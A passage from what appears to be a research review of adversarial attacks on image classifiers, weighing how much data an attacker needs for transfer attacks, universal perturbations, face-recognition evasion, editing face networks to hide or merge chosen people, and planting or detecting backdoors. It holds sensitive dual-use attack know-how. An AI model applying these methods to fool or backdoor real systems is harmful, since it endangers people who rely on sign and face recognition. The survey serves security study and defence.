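*A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, an undated draft by Wilkinson and Anley from the security company NCC Group, comes closest to the case of an attacker using a small sample to map a model's features. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and forced its features through a layer with only two dimensions, which reduced its accuracy from 95.81% to 94.34%. They then ran 64 test images through the network to see which features were active for which digits.

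Nearly 40 features shared the two dimensions. The features for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0, so a combination of a 3 and a 0 should look like a 5 after compression. Wilkinson and Anley made such an image by adding together the patterns that most strongly activate one feature of each digit, and the network confidently classified it as a 5. A cruder version they drew by hand in pure black and white also worked, which matters for physical attacks because attackers can't control individual pixels. The result may not be an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a picture that is half 3 and half 0 has no clear true class.

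The draft lists four conditions for the attack. The model must use superposition, and unrelated features must overlap enough for a manageable number of them to imitate the target feature. The attacker must be able to map the activation space and combine the chosen features in one input. In two dimensions, the overlaps are unusually large and easy to see. Wilkinson and Anley do not claim to have attacked a full-sized model.

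The 64 images were enough to match features with digits because Wilkinson and Anley could read the features and their positions directly from the network's weights. Without access to the network, they could have learned from the same images what a typical 3 and a typical 0 look like, but not that the network would classify the two together as a 5.

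## Experiments where the attacker has the sample but not the model

An attacker who cannot read the target's weights has to develop the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Some researchers let this attacker query the target, some forbid queries, and some add public models. The attacker uses their own images differently in each case.

### Letting the target label the images

Papernot and colleagues were the first to make such an attack practical against a model that the attacker could only query. Earlier attacks needed either the network's internals or a large labelled dataset. In this one, the attacker starts with a small set of unlabelled images, uses the target to label them, and trains a surrogate on those labels. This first surrogate is poor, so the attacker extends the set. For every image, the attacker finds the slight pixel change that would most affect the surrogate's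 score for the target's label. The attacker then adds a copy of the image with that change, uses the target to label the copy, and trains the surrogate again. The copies look odd, but their labels help locate the target's decision boundaries. Each round doubles the set, so n starting images become n × 2^ρ images after ρ rounds. Papernot and colleagues used six rounds, then made adversarial examples on the final surrogate and tried them on the target.

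When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise, the surrogates failed to learn, so queries alone would not have been enough. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) later estimated that a random input has about a 0.00001% chance of falling within the training distribution of a CIFAR-10 classifier. A few real images at least give the attacker a starting point for choosing queries.

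Papernot and colleagues trained the traffic-sign target on 35,000 of GTSRB's training images. One surrogate started from 500 images in the official test set and reached 60.12% accuracy. Two others, with different architectures, started from 1,000 and reached 71.42%. At a perturbation size the researchers considered hard for a person to notice, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples. Examples from the 500-image surrogate transferred at least as well as the others.

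Doubling the set in each of six rounds turns 500 images into 32,000 and 1,000 into 64,000, and the target has to label every one. The larger total is nearly twice the size of the target's own training set. Papernot and colleagues also tried slowing this growth by extending only a random selection of the images in later rounds. With handwritten digits, this cut the queries over ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600, but the surrogate matched the target somewhat less closely.

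### How good the surrogate has to be

The surrogate misread more than a quarter of ordinary signs, which would make it useless in a car, but about two-thirds of the attacks made with it worked. The attacker did not have to label any images or know what the 43 signs meant. They only needed to know that the target took pictures of signs and returned one of a fixed set of labels.

Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, give a formula that helps explain this. Training tries to minimise a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, and an attacker tries to increase it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is the direction that increases it fastest. If the attacker moves an image a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

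ε ‖g_T‖ cos θ,

where g_T is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The surrogate's accuracy does not appear in the formula. A surrogate can put the wrong name to many signs and still be roughly right about which changes to the pixels matter.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. Their traffic-sign evidence for this is limited to three surrogates with three different architectures, and their results for digits suggest the opposite. For digits, they trained nine surrogates from the same 150 starting images. Accuracy ranged from 68.99% to 82.81% and transfer from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the correlation between the two works out to about 0.88. Without the surrogate that copied the target's architecture, it is still about 0.81. Because the surrogates differed in architecture, this does not prove that higher accuracy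 causes better transfer. But it does suggest that a surrogate with 60% accuracy is a handicap, even if a tolerable one.

The traffic-sign test also cannot show that 500 images are as good as 1,000, because the architecture changed along with the number of images. The transfer rates are averages over all the signs. The surrogate may have learned very little about the rarest signs, and attacks on those may have failed much more often than average.

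Shafran and colleagues varied the size of the attacker's sample in a study of model copying, where the attacker wants a surrogate that does the target's job well. With a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, labelled by the target, the attacker's copy reached 79.21% accuracy. With half the training set it reached 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the target. The attacker could also query the target with images from other datasets. This improved the copy by up to 50% when the attacker had only 1% of the training set, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of it.

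Shafran and colleagues then compared copies trained on three kinds of label: the target's full list of scores, its predicted class alone, and the true class. The copies were almost equally accurate with all three. The target was therefore useful mainly for labelling images the attacker already had. Road signs are easy to label by hand, so someone attacking a sign classifier may not need most of the queries. The comparison with sign attacks is limited because Shafran and colleagues measured the copy's accuracy, not whether attacks on it would transfer, and they took the attacker's sample from the target's own training records.

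### Ten or twenty images and no queries

Li, Guo and Chen gave the attacker no queries and at most 20 images from two classes. Ordinary training works poorly with so few images, because a large network can memorise them using any incidental feature that separates the classes, such as a patch of sky in one corner. The network then stops learning anything useful. On new images of the same two classes, where guessing would be right half the time, two standard types of classifier averaged 68.49% and 63.65% accuracy. Data augmentation and other usual remedies helped only a little.

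Li, Guo and Chen replaced the classifier with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image with an encoder E and then redraws it with a decoder D. An ordinary autoencoder learns to redraw its input. It overfits less than a classifier because it has to get a whole picture right, not a single label, but nothing in its training makes it tell the classes apart. In their best method, prototypical reconstruction, the attacker picks one image from each class as its prototype, and the network has to redraw every image as the prototype of its class. Training minimises the average of

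‖D(E(x)) − p_y‖²

over the sample, where p_y is the prototype for the class y of image x. To turn one cat into a particular other cat, and one dog into a particular other dog, the network must work out which class it is looking at and must also produce thousands of correct pixel values. An accidental clue is less likely to be enough. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that drives the redrawn picture away from the right prototype and towards the wrong one.

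The table gives the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on the altered images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The two columns show results for different limits on how much any pixel can change, as a share of the full brightness range.

| Surrogate | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.55% | 87.55% |
| Ordinary classifier, 20 images | 81.29% | 81.64% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 20 images | 57.78% | 65.13% |
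| Autoencoder that restores rotated images, 20 images | 45.35% | 53.43% |
| Prototypical reconstruction, 20 images | 31.26% | 43.11% |
| Public ResNet-50, 1.2 million images | 36.26% | 39.24% |

With the larger limit, the attack based on 20 images did better than the one based on a public network trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets, but with the smaller limit it did worse. Reducing the limit weakened the 20-image attack by 12 percentage points and the public-network attack by only three, which suggests that the small sample gives a less precise direction and relies on a larger change to the image.

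Both limits are large. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that even 16/255, or about 0.06, is too large for measuring transfer, because a perturbation of that size can spoil the image for any model without exploiting a weakness that the models share. They prefer 4/255. Li, Guo and Chen saw moiré-like patterns in some of their own images at 0.1. But distortion can't fully explain the results, because the ordinary classifier's perturbations obeyed the same limit and had almost no effect.

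In the face experiments, the attacker had ten photographs of two people for each adversarial example. The targets were FaceNet and CosFace, two verification networks trained on the public dataset CASIA-WebFace. Prototypical reconstruction was the strongest small-sample method against FaceNet, and it also beat transfer from a network trained on a large dataset. The method that restores shuffled pieces of an image failed on faces, partly because shuffling destroys the arrangement of the features.

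Li, Guo and Chen also tried their images on Clarifai's celebrity-recognition service, which had identified all the original photographs correctly. With the 0.1 limit, which allows a fairly visible change, the ten-photograph attack lowered the service's accuracy to 15.40%. Adversarial examples from a public ArcFace network, trained on millions of faces, lowered it about as much, to 14.29%. With the 0.08 limit, the ten-photograph attack was weaker than the ArcFace attack, lowering accuracy to 33.67% compared with 21.85%.

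A small sample suits this task because the attacker wants to stop a person from being recognised, which takes some pictures of that person and some of anybody else. The attacker doesn't need to know who else is in the database. These tests did not cover the harder goal of making one person pass for another chosen person. The method is slow because the attacker trains a new surrogate, for up to 15,000 steps, for every image they want to alter.

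Li, Guo and Chen are among the few who have varied the sample size while measuring transfer. On ImageNet, prototypical reconstruction improved as they added images, even beyond 20, and still worked reasonably well with ten or even two. The methods that need no labels seemed to do better with fewer images, probably because the researchers capped the training time and a smaller set is quicker to learn. Nobody seems to have measured how transfer changes with sample size for traffic signs.

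### Training data against architecture

If the sample were the attacker's most important asset, an attacker with the actual training data should do much better than one with only similar data. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this on face recognition by separately varying the attacker's knowledge of the training data and of the architecture.

In the closed-set tests, Tong and colleagues built five target classifiers with different architectures. Each was trained to identify 100 people from the public VGGFace2 collection, using 150 photographs of each person. Attackers who knew the training data used the same photographs as the target, while attackers without the data used other VGGFace2 photographs of the same 100 people. Attackers who knew the architecture copied it, while those who didn't know it combined surrogates built with the other four architectures. Each attack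 altered one test photograph per person and succeeded if the target gave the wrong name.

The researchers tried small changes of at most 8/255 to every pixel, and three kinds of visible accessory: an eyeglass frame, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask with a coloured grid. They added the accessories to the images digitally. These are the average success rates over the five targets, calculated from the published figures.

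| What the attacker alters | Knows neither | Knows the training data | Knows the architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, slightly | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Eyeglass frame | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Replacing similar photographs with the real training set raised attack success rates by between one and eight percentage points, while learning the architecture raised them by between 15 and 44. The difference was starkest for the sticker attack on FaceNet, which succeeded 1% of the time with the training data and 92% with the architecture. Knowing the architecture did not help in one case. Slight changes to every pixel succeeded against one of the ArcFace networks 81% of the time with the architecture and 87% with neither the architecture nor the training data. Each rate for a single target comes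 from only 100 photographs, so differences of a few points may be chance.

Tong and colleagues concluded that knowing the architecture matters much more than knowing the training data, but their design supports a narrower conclusion about the data. Their attacker with "zero knowledge" had other photographs of the 100 people in the training data, taken from the same collection, which this report calls a sample from the same distribution. *FACESEC* therefore compares a very good sample with the training records themselves, and finds that the sample is nearly as useful to an attacker. It does not test an attacker who has no sample or only photographs of strangers.

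Tong and colleagues built their classifiers by taking a public face network with the same architecture, adding a final layer for the 100 people, and continuing the training. An attacker who knew the architecture therefore seems to have started from the same downloaded weights as the target, and those weights already contained most of what the target learned about faces. The large gain from knowing the architecture may come mainly from these shared weights. If so, it would be smaller against a company that trains its own network from scratch, even if the attacker knew its design.

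These results are compatible with the 2018 study of industry-grade face recognition, which found that the size of the surrogate's training set mattered more than its architecture. That study varied how much data the surrogate had, while *FACESEC* varied whether the data was the target's own. An attacker can gain a lot from having more photographs, even if using the same ones the target was trained on adds very little.

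The low figures in the first column are still evidence that a sample is not enough. The attacker had well-matched photographs of every person but lacked the right network to train on them, and the stickers and glasses nearly always failed.

### When the data comes from somewhere else

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, went further by giving the attacker data from a different source. They chose three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected 10,000 images through Bing and another 10,000 through Google. They then trained 72 classifiers with different combinations of source, architecture and class balance, and tested adversarial examples from each classifier on the others that did the same task.

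Architecture again made a large difference. Most attacks worked much better when the surrogate shared the target's architecture, whether or not their data came from the same source, and nearly failed when the architectures differed. On the men-and-women task, the attack best suited to transfer succeeded almost every time in four of the eight combinations of match and mismatch. Mismatched data also weakened attacks, but less consistently. As in *FACESEC*, the researchers adapted existing networks to the task, so classifiers with the same architecture probably had a common starting point.

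Alecci and colleagues also compared these attacks with crude edits that need no data and no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. The crude edits beat the calculated attacks in between 79 and 101 of 336 comparisons, depending on the task, and mostly when the architectures differed. A large sample gives an attacker little advantage when a black square works as well, although the square is much easier to see.

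Class balance also affected the results. When one class made up only 20% of the training images, attackers could easily get its members misclassified, but had great trouble getting members of the common class classified as the rare one. The same might be true of rare signs in GTSRB, but the finding comes from tasks with two classes, and a classifier with 43 may behave differently.

In a newer study of face images, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) attacked five detectors that distinguish real faces from generated ones, all trained on the same dataset. With a limit of 9/255, the strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on the detector it was made for and 89.8% on other detectors. When the altered images came from a second dataset, the rate on other detectors was 66.7%. The researchers took this as evidence that attackers do not need access to the defender's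 data distribution. But each surrogate had been trained on the same dataset as its targets, so the result shows that a surrogate with the right training data can be used on unfamiliar images, and leaves open how a surrogate trained on different data would do.

This confusion is common, partly because the standard experiment makes it hard to avoid. Andreina and colleagues observe that most earlier studies of transfer train the surrogate on the same data as the target and vary only the architecture.

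### Borrowing other people's models

An attacker today rarely has to train a surrogate from scratch, because thousands of trained networks are free to download. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 20 public ImageNet classifiers as surrogates to attack eight others, including four with defences. An adversarial example takes several steps to compute. With a standard attack, using the same four surrogates at every step gave an average success rate of 72.6%. Using all 20 at every step gave 93.2% but took five times the computing time and memory. Drawing a different random four at each step gave 88.4% and took no more time or memory than the fixed four.

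Yang and colleagues' attacker needed only the images to be altered. But all the surrogates had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as the targets, so the attacker was relying on a perfectly matched sample that other people had collected and used to train models. The experiment shows that public models can replace the attacker's sample when they do the same task as the target, but it did not test models that do a different task.

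Which public models work best depends on how the target was trained, especially whether its developer used adversarial training. In earlier experiments with digits, Papernot and colleagues' attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time against a target adversarially trained with perturbations as large as the attacker's. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks as both surrogates and targets, using ImageNet and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The figures are the targets' average accuracy under attack.

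| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

For these networks, at this perturbation size, adversarial training improved the surrogates. The gain was modest against ordinary targets and very large against adversarially trained ones. The theory of non-robust features had left open whether adversarial training helps or hurts a surrogate.

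*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found no consistent relationship between a model's robustness and how well attacks made on it transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. This does not contradict Awad and colleagues, since all 68 models already had a defence. Transfer may depend on the type of training rather than the degree of robustness.

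*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) recommends that an attacker who can use only a few surrogates mix ordinary and adversarially trained ones before mixing architectures. Removing all the ordinary surrogates hardly affected attacks on adversarially trained targets, and removing all the adversarially trained ones hardly affected attacks on ordinary targets. Within each group, however, surrogates of one architecture helped attacks on targets of another. Wang and colleagues likewise found that two networks with the same architecture may share few weaknesses if only one is robust, and that robust networks can share weaknesses across architectures.

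So *FACESEC*'s emphasis on architecture now looks too simple. Attacks built on a surrogate seem to transfer well when the surrogate processes images in much the same way as the target, which can result from a shared architecture, common starting weights or similar training. None of these requires the attacker to hold a sample, but an attacker who has to guess at all of them can partly compensate by using many different surrogates.

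High success rates in this literature also overstate the attacker's ability, because they usually count any wrong answer. This matters for road signs, where getting a stop sign misread is much easier than getting it read as a speed limit of the attacker's choice. Wang and colleagues found that when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and may change each pixel by no more than 4/255, most transfer attacks succeed almost 0% of the time.

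### Whether the attacker still needs a sample

Public face verification models already perform the same task as the target, and several were trained on large public collections. Tong and colleagues also attacked public verification networks, using other public networks as surrogates, without using the target's training data or architecture. Eyeglass frames succeeded 79% of the time against VGGFace and 54% against FaceNet. Against the closed-set versions of the same two networks, an attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture succeeded 23% and 13% of the time. Results for stickers were less even, at 56% and 13%, but most attacks transferred more easily between verification networks than between closed-set classifiers.

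An attacker who uses a public face recognition network as a surrogate still needs a few photographs to carry out the attack. To avoid recognition, they need the picture they will alter and another of the same person to push its embedding away from. To impersonate someone, they need a picture of that person. A collection of strangers' faces that resembles the training data adds little if the public network has already learned from millions of faces. On Clarifai's service, ArcFace did at least as well as surrogates trained on ten photographs. A closed-set classifier is different because no public model has a class for each person it recognizes. All of the closed-set attackers in *FACESEC* had photographs of the 100 people the classifier was trained to recognize.

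Traffic signs are an intermediate case. General image networks are free to download, but they must still be trained to recognise German sign classes. A few hundred or a few thousand labelled photographs should be enough for this, and GTSRB is public. The sample therefore has a clearer use here than in face verification and is much easier to get. It is still unclear how well a surrogate adapted with GTSRB would transfer to a car maker's classifier trained on private data from other cameras. None of these experiments trained a surrogate on one collection of signs and attacked a classifier trained on another.

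Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, studied an attack that does not need images from the target's own task. Their main targets were versions of CLIP, a family of networks that learn to match pictures with captions and can then classify images from written descriptions alone. Using up to 64 public CLIP networks as surrogates and, by default, pictures from ImageNet, they computed a single perturbation, limited to 12/255, that an attacker can add to any image. It also fooled CLIP networks that were not among the surrogates, on images from other datasets, and it worked better when they used more surrogates. But the targets were general-purpose networks, so a classifier trained specifically on traffic signs may resist this perturbation much better.

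## Experiments where the attacker also has the model

An attacker who has the target's parameters can alter a single image without any other data, so having other road-sign photographs doesn't help with this attack. The attacker can use the parameters to compute the gradient of the target's own loss, and therefore doesn't need to train a surrogate model or rely on the attack transferring from one.

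Photographs become useful to an attacker who has the model when the goal is a more general attack, such as one perturbation that works on unseen pictures or an altered model that still passes its recipient's tests. The parameters determine the network's response to every possible input, but nearly all possible inputs look like static. Real images show which internal directions ordinary inputs activate. They also let the attacker check that an altered model still classifies ordinary inputs correctly.

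### One perturbation for most images

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that changes a model's answer for most of the images it is added to. An early method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed about 3,000 images to find a pattern that worked on roughly 60% of images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, needed only 64 images to compute a pattern for VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. They added it to 50,000 other ImageNet images, changing no pixel by more than 10 of its 255 brightness levels. The pattern changed the network's answer for 60% of them, and for about 63% with better settings.

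The 64 images covered at most 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so most of the pictures that fooled the network belonged to classes missing from the sample. The attacker also didn't need labels. However, this fooling rate counts any change in the network's answer, even from one wrong class to another, and the attacker doesn't choose the new class.

Khrulkov and Oseledets aimed at a hidden layer instead of the final answer. If f(x) is the list of activations at that layer for an image x, a small perturbation ε changes it by

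f(x + ε) − f(x) ≈ J(x)ε.

J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each activation responds to each pixel. For a single image, the perturbation of a given size that disturbs the layer most is the leading singular vector of J(x), the input direction that the matrix stretches furthest. To find one perturbation for many images, they stacked the Jacobians of all 64 on top of one another and computed the leading singular vector of the stack. With ordinary Euclidean lengths, this means choosing ε to maximise

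Σ ‖J(xᵢ)ε‖² = εᵀ (Σ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ)) ε.

They used other measures of length, which limit the largest change to any pixel, but the reasoning is similar.

The formula may explain why so few images are enough. The perturbation depends on the images only through the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x), and each image contributes a whole matrix to that average rather than a single label. If the network stretches some direction strongly for nearly every image, averaging preserves that direction and largely removes those peculiar to one image. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the sine of the angle between the sample's leading direction and the true one is at most twice the error in the average, divided by the gap between its two largest eigenvalues. When one direction dominates, the gap is large, so a rough average is enough. Khrulkov and Oseledets did not report the gap, but their results fit this explanation, since 16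 images already gave a fooling rate of 56% and larger samples added little.

In one case, the images may have contributed nothing. The best perturbation for another network, ResNet50, came from its first convolution and had a fooling rate of 44%. Before the network applies a nonlinear function, a given change in the pixels changes the convolution's output by the same amount for every image. The convolution's Jacobian is therefore the same for every image, and an attacker could compute it from the weights alone.

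The patterns that worked best came from early layers and looked like dense arrangements of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that these patterns interfere with edge detection, which most image networks learn. If so, the sample need not resemble the training data closely, and almost any ordinary photographs might work, although they did not test images from another source. Their transfer results also suggest that networks share a weakness. The VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 60% of the time and ResNet50 47% of the time, slightly more often than the patterns made for those two networks did.

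The attacker also needs real images to choose the layer, because the strongest disturbance inside a network does not always have the largest effect on its answers. In VGG-19, one later layer had a singular value about four times that of the best layer, but the pattern computed from it fooled the network only 52% of the time. Khrulkov and Oseledets compared layers using all 50,000 test pictures. An attacker could use far fewer, since 300 images are enough to estimate a rate near 50% with a standard error of about three percentage points.

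The 2017 method is less effective on many newer networks. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, tried it on nine networks and found fooling rates between 13% and 50%. Their own version changes only 5% of the pixels, but by up to the full brightness range, which is much easier to see. With 256 unlabelled images, it reached fooling rates from 15% on EfficientNetB3 to 95% on ResNet152. They also used 5,000 further images to choose the layer and other settings.

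For one vision transformer, the best pattern was a nearly regular grid along the borders of the square patches into which the network divides each picture. An attacker could learn the patch size from a description of the architecture. Neither study used traffic signs or faces, but both suggest that, in this kind of attack, the attacker gets most of the information from the model and very little from the sample.

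### Images far from the training data

Adversarial training makes white-box attacks harder, but it does not protect all images equally. It uses only perturbed training images, so it does not directly protect a new image that lies far from all of them. The network may still classify such an image correctly when it is unperturbed, because accuracy often extends further from the training data than robustness does.

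Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this by measuring how far each test image lay from the training set. They ran the images through a network and averaged the distances to the five nearest training images:

D(x) = (1/5) Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖,

where h(x) is the vector of activations for image x, and the sum covers the five neighbours. They then attacked every image that the adversarially trained network had classified correctly.

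Attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 succeeded much more often on German traffic-sign images far from the training data than on images close to it. Zhang and colleagues report this as a trend, without an overall success rate for signs. They saw the same pattern with CIFAR-10, where 37.9% of all attacks succeeded. They call the sign dataset "German Traffic Sign" and cite a companion benchmark about finding signs in whole street scenes, so their images may not be exactly those of GTSRB.

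An image's distance from the training set is an imperfect guide to its vulnerability. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the contrast of handwritten digits by 30%, the network still classified 98.4% of them correctly. But the attack's success rate rose from 9.7% to 82.45%, even though they tightened the limit on the perturbation to match the lower contrast. By their measure, the faded digits were hardly any further from the training set than the originals. They did not repeat this test on traffic signs.

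An attacker who has the model can find vulnerable photographs without D by running the attack on each one. Knowing the distribution still helps them decide which photographs to take. GTSRB contains only daytime images, so signs at night are likely to be far from the training data. A classifier adversarially trained on GTSRB may be less robust on them, if it can recognize them at all.

An attacker who wants to know which lighting conditions the training set lacks may learn more from a published description of how the data was collected than from a small sample. A random sample may miss a rare lighting condition, just as it may miss a rare sign, so an attacker who sees no such images in it cannot be sure that the training set has none.

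The blind-spot results also make it harder to estimate the risk from real attackers using benchmark slices. The success rate on a slice is usually an upper estimate of a real attacker's success rate. But an adversarially trained model resists attacks best on images that closely match its training data, so an attacker who has the model and photographs signs under different conditions could succeed more often than attacks on the benchmark do.

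### Changing a face recognition model for chosen people

Many developers download trained networks instead of training their own, which gives an attacker a chance to alter a model before passing it on. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) consider an attacker who downloads a public face verification network, edits only its last layer and uploads it again, presented as an improved version. The edited network either fails to match photographs of one chosen person with each other, or treats two chosen people as the same person. The attack needs no trigger, so the chosen people don't have to wear or carry anything unusual.

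The attack relies on how FaceNet, the network tested, arranges faces. Each embedding has 512 dimensions. Photographs of one person point in roughly the same direction, and the directions for different people are nearly at right angles. If the last layer drops the component along one person's direction, it removes what that person's photographs have in common. What remains is mostly incidental variation, which points in many directions, so the photographs stop matching. Another person's embedding loses very little, because the loss for an unrelated direction averages 1/512 of the squared length, or about 0.2%.

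An attacker can merge two people in a similar way, by removing the direction that separates them. Both changes also affect other people to some extent, because the network must fit far more than 512 people into 512 dimensions, so their directions overlap slightly, as in superposition.

Zehavi and colleagues measured the effects on LFW, the standard collection of test faces. After the attack hid a randomly chosen person, FaceNet classified 97.41% of the pairs of photographs of that person as mismatches. Its accuracy on other people fell only from 99.35% to 99.32%. Hiding ten people in one network lowered accuracy to 98.87%, while the success rate for each remained above 96%. Merging two random people worked 94.82% of the time on the same test, but only 77.48% on a harder one with a stricter threshold for a match. These averages could conceal a larger effect on a few people who closely resemble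 someone the attacker has chosen.

The attacker needs photographs only of the people they want to hide or merge. They don't need the training set or the gallery of people enrolled in the system that later uses the network. This is one of the few attacks on face recognition where the attacker could realistically get the required sample, since someone who wants to hide from recognition can photograph themselves. To be mistaken for another person, they also need photographs of that person.

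A handful of photographs should locate a person's direction fairly well. Suppose that two photographs of the same person typically have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and otherwise vary independently. The average of five would have a cosine of about 0.91 with the person's true central direction, and the average of 20 about 0.98. An attacker without the network could not tell from the same photographs where it places that person.

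These photographs are not a sample from the training distribution, because Zehavi and colleagues took them from a separate collection, Pins Face Recognition, while the networks were trained on VGGFace2 or CASIA-WebFace. In the terms used for the attacker's data, they show the same subject from another source, and they include only the chosen people.

The people in the Pins collection are celebrities, and VGGFace2 also consists largely of celebrities' photographs from the internet, so the network was probably trained on other photographs of many of the same people. The principle should also apply to people who were not in its training data, because verification depends on placing each person's photographs close together, but a test with private individuals would be more convincing.

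### Adding a backdoor without spoiling the model

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must instead alter parts of the network so that it gives the wrong answer when a trigger is present but keeps its ordinary answers otherwise. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can do this by editing the parameters directly, without retraining the network. The paper assumes that an attacker who alters an already trained model has a few samples from a similar distribution, which could come from the internet.

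Hong and colleagues used the sample to find neurons the network didn't need. They switched off neurons one at a time and checked whether accuracy fell, and about 100 images were enough for this step. With 50 to 250 images in total, their attack succeeded at least 96% of the time across four datasets and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. On a dataset of public figures' faces, the altered network correctly identified 99% of ordinary photographs and gave the attacker's chosen name for 99% of photographs with the trigger.

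Hong and colleagues assume the attacker has similar images from public sources, but they drew the 100 images for the accuracy check at random from the same distribution as the target's data. This gave the attacker data closer to the target's than they had assumed, so the results don't show how well the attack would work with independently collected images.

A small sample is also a limited check on accuracy. If switching off a neuron changes none of the answers for 100 images, the true share of affected images could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The rarest signs in GTSRB make up a smaller share than that. A random sample of 100 will often contain no images of a given rare sign, so the attacker could ruin the classifier's performance on that sign without noticing. A recipient who tests that sign might then discover that something is wrong.

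On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues needed only 50 images for a success rate of 100%, whereas a backdoor planted through the training data needed at least 1,000 altered images to do about as well. The attacker with 50 images also had the model and could edit it, so the difference doesn't show that those images were more informative.

Traffic signs have proved harder to attack in more recent work. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the training distribution, and reports average success rates of 61% to 75% on three GTSRB classifiers. Results varied widely between runs, and the classifiers lost 0.4 to 7.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

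### Inspecting a model with a few clean images

The recipient of a model may also have only a small sample. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who gets a model from an untrusted supplier and wants to check it for backdoors before using it in, say, a self-driving car. The developer has a few clean images and can query the model, but has neither its parameters nor its training data. Many black-box attackers are in the same position, though with a different aim.

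The method searches for a trigger that makes the model give the same wrong answer for nearly all the clean images. It starts with a random trigger of a known type, such as a small patch, and changes it step by step, using the model's confidence scores to judge whether each change helps. If the search finds a trigger that works on almost every image, the developer treats the model as backdoored. The developer needs real images because a trigger's success rate is defined by its effect on ordinary inputs.

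Popovic and colleagues found 32 images sufficient, and simple probability suggests why. A trigger that works on half of all images would work on all of 32 random images only about once in four billion trials. Searching 10,000 candidates for each of 43 signs takes 430,000 trials, so a mediocre trigger is unlikely to work on all 32 by luck. This is only a rough guide, because the search builds on its earlier results and could gradually fit the trigger to those images.

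The table shows the share of backdoored GTSRB classifiers that the method detected, for one network architecture. The method wrongly flagged 0% to 4% of the clean classifiers.

| Type of trigger | Backdoor affects every sign | Backdoor affects one sign |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 100% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 98% | 76% |
| Image filter | 96% | 74% |

Backdoors that affect only one sign were harder to find, except when the trigger was a patch. Finding them also requires a larger sample, because Popovic and colleagues search images from one class at a time when a backdoor treats the classes differently. A developer who wanted 32 images of every sign would need 1,376 if they chose what to photograph, and far more if they drew the images at random.

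The developer also has to trust the clean images. In the threat model of Popovic and colleagues, the attacker supplies a few of these images along with the model. An attacker who knows the developer will use them for the inspection has a reason to choose them carefully. It would therefore be safer for the developer to collect their own images, which is easy for road signs.

Clean images can sometimes help repair a model as well as inspect it. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored sign classifiers on about 390 clean images, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 75.0% to 4.9% for one architecture, but only from 70.8% to 56.2% for another.

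The search can miss a new type of trigger that doesn't behave like a known one, a limitation that Popovic and colleagues compare to that of antivirus software. Searching for triggers also doesn't help with a face network altered to hide or merge particular people, because ordinary photographs of those people produce the errors without a trigger. The developer would have to test the network on photographs of the people affected, and only the attacker knows who they are. The network would appear to work normally on a sample of other people, even one that matched the training data perfectly.

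## Experiments where the attacker can add training examples

An attacker who cannot edit a model's weights can still plant a backdoor if the developer trains on images the attacker supplied. The attacker can then use some photographs to change the model as well as to learn about it.

In the simplest version, the attacker takes pictures from several classes, adds a trigger such as a small coloured square, and gives them all the label of one target class. Only the square predicts the label they share, so the network learns to associate the square with that class. But anyone who checks the data may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only pictures that already belong to the target class.

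### Why correct labels make the attack harder

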